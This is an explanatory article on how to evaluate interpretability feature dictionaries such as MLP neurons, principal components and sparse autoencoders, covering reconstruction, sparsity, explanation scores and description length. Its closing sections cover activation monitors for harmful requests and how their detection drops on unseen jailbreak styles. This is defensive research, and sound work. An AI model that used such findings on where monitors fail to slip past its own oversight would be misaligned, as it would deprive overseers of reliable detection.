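# How to evaluate interpretability feature dictionaries when no single use is fixed

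## What is a feature dictionary, and why is there more than one to choose from?

A feature dictionary is a set of features that researchers use to describe the internal state of a neural network. The network holds this state as long lists of numbers. Researchers use the dictionary to rewrite each list as a combination of features, which they hope people can understand. One feature might respond to French text and another to program code. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have several ways to build dictionaries, and the resulting dictionaries describe the same numbers differently. How to rank them is an open question, and it is hardest to answer when nobody has decided what the dictionary is for.

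### Activation vectors and the two senses of "neuron"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand long, and updates that list at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and most of the candidate units are directions in that space.

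Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a running total, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard MLP block as

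MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the block's input vector. The matrix W₁ turns it into a much longer vector, σ acts on each entry separately, and the down-projection W₂ brings the result back to the width of the stream. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The MLP neurons are the entries of the longer vector, after σ and before W₂. They are the easiest candidate dictionary to obtain, since they come with the network. However, papers use the word "neuron" in two senses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for units that the architecture singles out, as σ does here. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any single entry of any hidden vector, including entries of the residual stream and of the MLP block's output, where no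 such function acts. A less confusing name for entries in general is raw coordinates. The choice of sense affects comparisons with learned dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs as their "neurons", and that MLP neurons in the narrow sense do far better at tracing computations.

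### When an axis is special

It may not be obvious why an elementwise function like σ should matter so much. Take the vector (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the same vector has coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU leaves those coordinates alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The two routes disagree, so the outcome depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. Axes that the architecture singles out like this form a privileged basis. (Strictly, a basis is a set of directions that describes every vector in exactly one way, though authors often stretch the word to cover larger sets.)

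A privileged basis may encourage a network to align meaningful quantities with its axes, but it doesn't guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues treat such a basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron means anything. Brown, Vyas and Bansal report in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that separately trained networks don't converge on the same axes.

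The residual stream should have no privileged basis. Every block reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so rotating the stream and adjusting all those matrices to match would give the same network in different coordinates. By this argument, a raw coordinate of the stream is no better than a random direction.

Trained models do not quite match this description. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values at a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter transformer. Rotating a whole trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need those particular axes to work. They ruled out normalisation as the cause and nearly ruled out numerical rounding, which left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main remaining candidate. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged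 basis in transformer* supports this conclusion, reporting that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no privileged coordinates.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives the algebra behind the suspicion. Adam scales each parameter's step using a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Squaring numbers one by one and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring, so Adam's path depends on the coordinates even where the loss does not. The training algorithm therefore affects the stream's raw coordinates, which explains why some of them look odd but gives little reason to expect that they represent anything.

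### More features than dimensions

MLP neurons are better candidates for interpretable units, but many of them are still hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, though there is no agreed definition.) Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them through a ReLU. The network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored additional ones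 along overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how features can overlap without harm. Three features are represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If two features are active at equal strength, each reads back at half its true value. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as when no feature is active. The scheme therefore works only if features are seldom active together.

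But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that two features can be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. In their example, one neuron either fires or does not, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If it holds, a dictionary with only as many units as dimensions cannot give every feature its own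 unit.

### Fitted dictionaries

One can list a network's neurons and test them in turn, but a space has infinitely many directions. Finding good ones therefore takes some kind of optimisation, as Mueller and colleagues observe, and the remaining candidates differ in the choice of what to optimise.

Principal components are the oldest of these. The first is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A few components often capture much of the variation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important components of AlexNet, an early image classifier, explained the network more completely than its most important neurons, and that people in a user study found the components easier to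 interpret. But there are never more components than dimensions, which is a serious limit if superposition is real. Variation is also only a rough measure of importance, since activations can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes the limit on numbers. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector x from a few active elements of a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder first computes how strongly each element fires:

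f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

A decoder then adds up the corresponding directions, which are the columns of W_dec, to give the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, favours descriptions in which most of the fᵢ are zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Each decoder column normally has length one. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making more of the fᵢ zero.

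Each element of the dictionary, with its rule for firing and the direction it writes, is called a latent. Shi and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because it doesn't assume that a latent matches a feature of the network, which still has to be established. Researchers choose the number of latents, so it isn't a count of the network's features. Bricken and colleagues, for example, used 8 billion activation vectors from the same 512 MLP neurons to fit dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents.

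The L1 penalty also weakens the activations of latents that should be firing, and several later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit to a batch of tokens as a whole. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the vector by itself.

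Unlike SAEs and principal components, supervised directions need labels. Someone names a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a direction to the difference. One way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, and use its weights as the direction. A simpler way is to subtract the average activation vector of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. Several such directions form a dictionary whose units have names from the start, but it includes only concepts its maker thought to look for.

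### One vector, two exact descriptions

With so many candidates, a natural test would be how well each dictionary reproduces the activation vectors. A small example shows why that is not enough. Take three directions in the plane, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Then

(3, 4) = 3·d1 + 4·d2 = 5·d3

Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly, so reconstruction accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Infinitely many other descriptions are also exact, since (3 − 0.6t)·d1 + (4 − 0.8t)·d2 + t·d3 gives the same vector for any t between 0 and 5.

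An SAE's loss favors one of these combinations, because the L1 penalty is proportional to 7 − 0.4t, which is smallest at t = 5, where only d3 is active. But suppose d1 stands for French, d2 for legal language, and d3 for French legal language. Someone who wants to know whether a text is French can use the first description, where the French unit has a value of 3. In the second, that unit is inactive, and the information is in d3, which someone checking for French might never look at. The second description is better for someone who wants the shortest summary of the text.

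Sparsity does not settle the ranking of whole dictionaries either. The dictionary of d1 and d2 can describe every vector in the plane exactly, and so can the dictionary of d3 and d4, where d4 = (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to d3. Describing (3, 4) takes two active units in the first dictionary and one in the second. Describing (3, 0) takes one in the first, as 3·d1, and two in the second, as 1.8·d3 − 2.4·d4. Which dictionary is sparser overall therefore depends on the vectors being described, and the sparser one may not be the one whose units somebody needs.

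### Built first, used later

Feature dictionaries are usually trained before their specific uses are known. Gemma Scope, for instance, is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, made for anyone to use. Arora and colleagues took SAEs from a similar collection, Llama Scope, for their comparison of circuits. Training such collections is expensive, and their makers have to choose the width, sparsity and layer without knowing what questions users will want to answer.

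Feature dictionaries have several quite different uses. Monitoring means checking a running model's activation vectors for a property named in advance. Editing means changing the model's behaviour by raising or lowering chosen units, preferably without affecting anything else. Auditing means searching a model for problems that nobody has named yet, so the candidates have to come from the dictionary itself. Circuit tracing means working out, step by step, which units influence which others to produce a particular output.

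In other areas of machine learning, a measurement such as the loss on held-out data usually shows whether a method is working. Bricken and colleagues looked for some time for an equivalent for their dictionaries but found none that satisfied them. That leaves the question of how to judge whether one dictionary is better than another when they must be built before anyone knows their use.

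## What can be measured without naming a use?

Several measurements require only a model, some text and a dictionary. They cover how accurately the dictionary reproduces activation vectors, how many units it needs to do so, and how easily someone can describe what those units respond to. Good scores on all of these are desirable, but each score can improve without the dictionary becoming more useful.

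### Accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activation vectors. It depends on how large a model's activations are, so it cannot compare dictionaries across models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found an average error of 0.00034 for SAEs trained on one model and 146 for SAEs trained on another. Explained variance removes the scale:

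explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens, and x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing x̄ every time scores 0. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

Like principal components, explained variance favours the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not they affect the output. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variation, a dictionary that captures only that direction scores 0.9. Loss recovered is a measure based on the output itself. Researchers run the model with the reconstructions spliced in at one layer and see how well it still predicts the next token:

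loss recovered = (L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_spliced is its loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activation vectors, and L_removed is its loss when zeros replace them. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0. The dictionary then recovers 6.65/7, or 95%, of the loss. But zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the baseline used the average vector instead of zeros and the loss rose only to 5.0, the same dictionary would score 83%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting the increase in loss directly, which would be 0.35 here.

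Neither measure depends on whether anyone can understand the units. The raw coordinates reproduce every vector exactly, so they score 1 on both. Allowing more latents to fire usually raises both scores, so papers report accuracy alongside a measure of sparsity.

### Sparsity and dead latents

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token:

L0 = E[number of latents with |fᵢ(x)| > τ]

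The cut-off τ is zero or close to it. A low L0 means a reader has only a few units to look at for each token. But in Zhang and Wang's benchmark, the median L0 of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, was 127% of the number of dimensions in the original vectors, so a reader would have had fewer numbers to look at in those vectors.

Giving a combination of concepts its own latent, like the earlier unit for French legal language, can lower L0 without improving the description. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) replace two latents, one for concept A and one for concept B, with three: A without B, B without A, and both together. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, but no single latent now tracks A. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector in the data has perfect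 accuracy and an L0 of 1, but it only copies the data.

Researchers also count dead latents, which rarely or never fire and so waste capacity. Zhang and Wang cite an earlier SAE in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The count depends heavily on the threshold. Over about 122,000 tokens, almost all the latents in their benchmark fired at least once. But when they counted every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000 as dead, the typical share of dead latents ranged from near zero to about 80%, depending on the SAE design. This threshold would also count a latent for a rare but important concept as dead. A dictionary can also have few dead latents because several near-copies divide up the occurrences of one concept.

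### Describing what a latent responds to

Accuracy and sparsity don't measure whether the latents mean anything to people. For that, researchers usually rely on automated interpretability scores, which take two steps. First, a language model called the explainer reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they share. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, the explainer read 40 passages per latent, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. Second, another model, the scorer, uses only the description to predict when the latent will fire on new text.

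OpenAI researchers introduced this method for neurons in 2023. Their scorer predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. According to Zhang and Wang, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher. Later pipelines give the scorer simpler tasks. In detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. These changes, together with open-weight models, cut the cost of scoring 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to about $1,300.

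Scores depend heavily on the choice of metric and test text. Most latents are inactive on most text, so a scorer that always answers "no" will usually be right. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* warns that plain accuracy is misleading for this reason. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case the description "mentions of Socrates" gets a perfect score even though it misses half of what the latent does.

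Some scores also favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires only on the three pets. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". A better score divides the number of pictures that both fit and activate by the number that do either. This gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

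The first of these flawed scores is common. Researchers get it when they show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by removing correct labels or adding wrong ones and checking whether the scores fell as they should. Only five passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the overlap score that picked out "pet".

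Even a well-designed score does not show that a latent has a single meaning. If a latent responds to five unrelated things, a long enough description can list all five and predict its behaviour well. Zhang and Wang conclude that these scores measure whether someone can put a latent's behaviour into words, not whether it represents one concept.

A low explanation score may be the fault of the latent or of the explainer. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts diagnose latents from an SAE with 16,384 latents. They compared the experts' diagnoses with a rule based on scores alone, using as a reference 233 latents that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. Of the latents labelled as having no coherent pattern, the rule classed 58% as well explained. The reference labels are one person's judgement, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it suggests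 that bad latents can also get high scores.

Interpretability can be measured without written descriptions of the latents, which takes the explainer out of the process. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people five passages, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked them to find the odd one out. The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of this judging.

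They also tried a test that needs less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether the activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text. Its scores correlated much less with human judgement (0.48), probably because it compares whole passages and gives little weight to the tokens on which the latent fires.

### Does the latent fire when it should?

Suppose a latent fires on some passages about watermelons and misses other such passages at random. The passages it fires on still have an obvious theme, so it would do well on the odd-one-out test. A description such as "watermelons" might also score well if the negative examples are random text, which will seldom mention watermelons. But anyone using this latent to find passages about watermelons would miss many of them.

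Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this failure directly. They collect 15 passages that activate a latent and ask a language model to write ten similar ones, without giving it any description of the latent. They then run the new passages through the original model:

sensitivity = new passages on which the latent fires / all new passages

A low score could mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents with genuine activating passages and unrelated text, and asked human judges, who didn't know which was which, to rate them. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the genuine ones as indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, so the failures came mostly from the latents.

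Sensitivity adds information to the interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. This is a drawback of wider SAEs, which usually look better on reconstruction and interpretability. However, Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when the passages were shortened, so these averages leave out 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger.

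Sensitivity is also easy to inflate, because a latent that fires on everything scores 1. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 scored somewhat better. Sensitivity is therefore best read alongside a measure that penalises firing on the wrong text.

### Putting accuracy and sparsity on one scale

A dictionary can usually gain accuracy by giving up some sparsity, and the measures so far offer no exchange rate between the two. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting both in bits. Imagine sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each vector, the message lists which latents are active and how strongly. Identifying one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, and if each value takes B bits, the length of the message is at most about

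L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Suppose 20 of 16,384 latents are active. Each active latent takes 14 bits for its index, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and 8 bits for its value, so the message is 20 × (14 + 8) = 440 bits long. Sending 2,304 raw coordinates at 8 bits each takes 18,432 bits, about 42 times as many.

This comparison overstates the dictionary's saving, because the reconstruction is only approximate. One remedy is to send a correction as well. If the dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the remaining error has a tenth of the original variance. If that error is spread evenly over the coordinates, sending it at the original precision takes only about 1.7 fewer bits per coordinate (½ log₂ 10) than sending the raw vector. The correction takes about 14,600 bits and the whole message about 15,000, which is only 18% less than sending the raw coordinates. Most of the apparent saving came from leaving out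 part of the vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and compare only dictionaries that stay within it, though somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

The receiver also needs the decoder. At 8 bits per entry, 16,384 directions of 2,304 entries each take about 302 million bits. That adds about 302 bits per vector if the dictionary is used to describe a million vectors, but only 0.3 bits if it is used for a billion. Whether a wide dictionary is worth the extra bits therefore depends partly on how much text one wants to describe.

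Counting bits discourages the extreme dictionaries that L0 rewards. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per value it needs 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for the raw activations. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but would need about 2,006 bits just to say which latent was active and how strongly. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, but it multiplies two terms that its own formula adds.)

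Description length also gives a rule for splitting, which is worthwhile when it shortens the description. In the example of concepts A and B, each is present on 10% of tokens, and we encode only whether each latent is on or off. If the concepts are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. Encoding two latents then takes 0.94 bits per token on average, and encoding three (A alone, B alone and both together) takes 0.95, so splitting makes the description slightly longer even though it lowers L0. If the concepts occur together on 9% of tokens, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60, so splitting shortens the description.

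In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest learned whole digits and the densest learned small fragments, while the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. The result is encouraging, though the setting is much simpler than a language model.

A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires that a reader can understand each active latent separately and then add up the explanations. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* also recommends using description length, because explaining an SAE's latents only after training it can leave several competing explanations of the same activations, and description length gives a way to choose among them.

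In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that no such choice can be wholly neutral. They divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length needed to describe the model's components and how they fit together, which is the same for every reader. The second is the length needed to connect those components to concepts the reader already has. A lawyer might need only a few words to understand a latent for French legal language, while someone else might need separate explanations of the language and the subject. A dictionary that shortens the first part is better for a given reader only if any increase in the second part is smaller.

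Researchers can compute the first part but have no agreed way to measure the second. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using codes that give shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. These codes would make the two parts agree more often, but only if the assumptions about what people find easy are correct.

### The atomic interpretable unit framework

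Zhang and Wang think researchers have accumulated measures without first saying what the measures are for. They propose aiming for a set of "atomic interpretable units" that people can use to meaningfully explain a model's outputs and intervene on its computations. They argue that ordinary tokens are unsuitable because one token can play too many roles. If we attribute an output to the word "Socrates" in a logical argument, we could mean the name, the subject of a premise or the variable in a pattern of reasoning.

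They derive their criteria by imagining a set of concepts and a set of units that ideally match one to one. This ideal gives the first four criteria below. The fifth comes from the limits of human attention, since nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms, however clear each term is.

| Criterion | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units represent the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
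| Completeness | Every concept has a unit | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | No unit represents several concepts | DAME |
| No dead units | Every unit represents a concept | Firing frequency |
| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active at once | L0 |

Most of these measures are familiar, but DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) is new. It starts from the observation that a plain average counts every latent equally, although some account for much more of the activation than others. A latent's dominance on one input is its share of the total:

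ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

DAME ranks latents by their average dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples from each. An explainer describes each sampled latent in at most 15 words, which leaves little room to list unrelated meanings. Using only the description, a scorer must order three passages that have low, medium and high activation. The score is the share of orderings that are exactly right, and guessing would give about 17%. Because every question includes all three levels, the scorer can't answer "no" every time. Results can be reported by group or as an average weighted by dominance.

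Zhang and Wang applied the method to more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. Only about 65% of the SAEs showed this small gap, and two of the seven designs had no significant difference. But the gap persisted when the researchers compared latents that fired equally often, and when they used different explainers and scorers on a smaller set. A similar pattern appeared in synthetic data with known concepts, where no language model did the judging.

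The difference in redundancy was larger. Zhang and Wang called two latents redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many redundant connections as active latents overall.

In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but together only seven times, so they looked like different units. Yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The usual measures can miss it because it need not harm reconstruction or L0, and it can even reduce the number of dead latents.

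These findings are a good reason to look at dominant latents separately, but dominance measures the size of a latent's activation, not its importance to the model, which depends on what later layers do with it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a dictionary that meets their criteria may not work for interventions.

### Is explanation itself a use?

The framework's objective is broader than monitoring or editing, but it is still a use, because it assumes a person who wants to explain and change a model's behaviour through a manageable number of units. If a computer program read the units instead, the argument for per-input sparsity would no longer hold.

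A dictionary that is good for explanation may also be good for other uses, if those uses depend on understanding its units. This is plausible for auditing, where someone has to make sense of whatever they find. It is less convincing for monitoring a single known property, which requires only one reliable unit, so redundant or dead latents elsewhere in the dictionary would do no harm.

Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. A latent for French legal language represents one concept if the set includes "French legal language", and two if it includes only "French" and "legal language". Their framework does not determine which set is right, which likely depends on what someone wants to know.

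Even with an agreed set of concepts, the criteria can conflict. Across 246 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between their measures of completeness and monosemanticity, and −0.88 among the narrowest dictionaries. Better reconstruction tended to come with latents that were harder to describe. Ranking those dictionaries requires deciding how to weigh completeness against monosemanticity, and someone who needs to detect a particular property may weigh them differently from someone who needs to edit the model.

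## Which dictionary is best for monitoring a known property?

A company that monitors a model's live traffic knows in advance which property to look for, such as whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack or contains a customer's home address. People can therefore collect labelled examples of the property, build a detector from a dictionary's units and count the detector's mistakes. In most published comparisons, supervised directions fitted to whole activation vectors detect known properties better than SAE latents do, though there is at least one clear exception.

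### What a monitor needs to get right

The property is usually rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful requests (its recall) while raising an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, which is fewer than 1 in 100. With recall r, false-alarm rate a and a share p of harmful requests, the general formula is

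share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + a(1 − p))

Perfect recall would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real at 90% recall.

Research papers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is more informative for a monitor, because detectors with the same AUC can differ widely in how much they catch at that rate. For example, one detector might rank every harmful request above 99% of harmless requests but below the other 1%, while another ranks 99% of harmful requests above all the harmless ones and the remaining 1% below them. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but if the false-alarm rate must stay under 1%, the first catches no harmful requests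 and the second catches 99% of them.

A monitor also has to work on text unlike its training examples and use little enough compute to run on everything. Activation vectors are attractive mainly because using them adds little compute, since the model produces them anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

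### Sparse probing

The standard way to test a dictionary's units as detectors is sparse probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, do it in four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled texts and pass the activation vector of each text's last token through the SAE's encoder, which gives one value per latent.
2. Rank the latents by the gap between their average value on texts with the property and their average value on texts without it.
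3. Keep the k latents with the largest gaps and fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of their values into a probability: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢfᵢ))).
4. Measure the result on texts that played no part in the first three steps.

The details of these tests vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, ranks latents by how much information their firing gives about the label, and reports results for k = 1, 20 and 100. The *sae-probes* suite packages the tests of Kantamneni and colleagues as a benchmark, with settings for normal, scarce and unbalanced data.

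At small k, the score mostly measures how concentrated a concept is in the dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for French, and another has ten latents for French law, French recipes and so on, each covering a tenth of all French text. At k = 1, a probe can detect all French text with the first dictionary but only a tenth of it with the second. At k = 10, it can detect all French text with either. Rotating the axes of the activation space also changes the score at k = 1, because it changes every raw coordinate. It doesn't affect a probe on the whole vector, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same predictions. A high score at k = 1 is useful to someone who wants to inspect a single unit, but monitoring doesn't require a small k.

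We would also expect one-latent detectors to do worse than probes fitted to labels, because their directions are learned without labels. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries passes a threshold, so a one-latent detector is a linear probe. A probe fitted to labels can use the same direction or find a better one. The SAE could still do better when labels are few or unreliable, because choosing among a few meaningful latents leaves less room to overfit.

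### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar. They used layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared SAE probes with five methods that used the activation vectors directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

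Their main comparison simulates someone choosing a method. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes were useful, adding them should have improved the test AUC.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The researchers also cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in either setting. Label noise would also make the validation data wrong, so to test it they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half the labels. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

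SAE probes also tended to do worse on text that differed from the training data. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

The way a probe combines tokens makes a large difference. Earlier work found a small advantage for SAE probes that use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. A latent's maximum shows whether a concept appeared at all, so max-pooling suits latents much better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary. With max-pooling, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% without it. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines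 could also learn which tokens to weight most.

This may explain part of a more favourable result from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on raw GPT-4o activations when little computing power was available per request. When more was available, they recommended asking the model about the text, for instance whether it contains violence, and fitting an ordinary probe to the activations that follow.

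The 113-dataset study tested only one layer. A reader objected to this in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, pointing out that a concept might be concentrated in a few latents at some other layer, while a probe on the whole vector can work with whichever layer is tested. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but predicted that it would make little difference.

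In the same study, SAEs with higher L0 made better probes, although their descriptions of each token are longer and harder to read. This is a reason not to choose an SAE for monitoring by its general scores.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to real monitoring. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that use jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying). They trained detectors on four kinds of jailbreak and tested them on two others. They also included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words, so that a detector could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

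An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled similar text well, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

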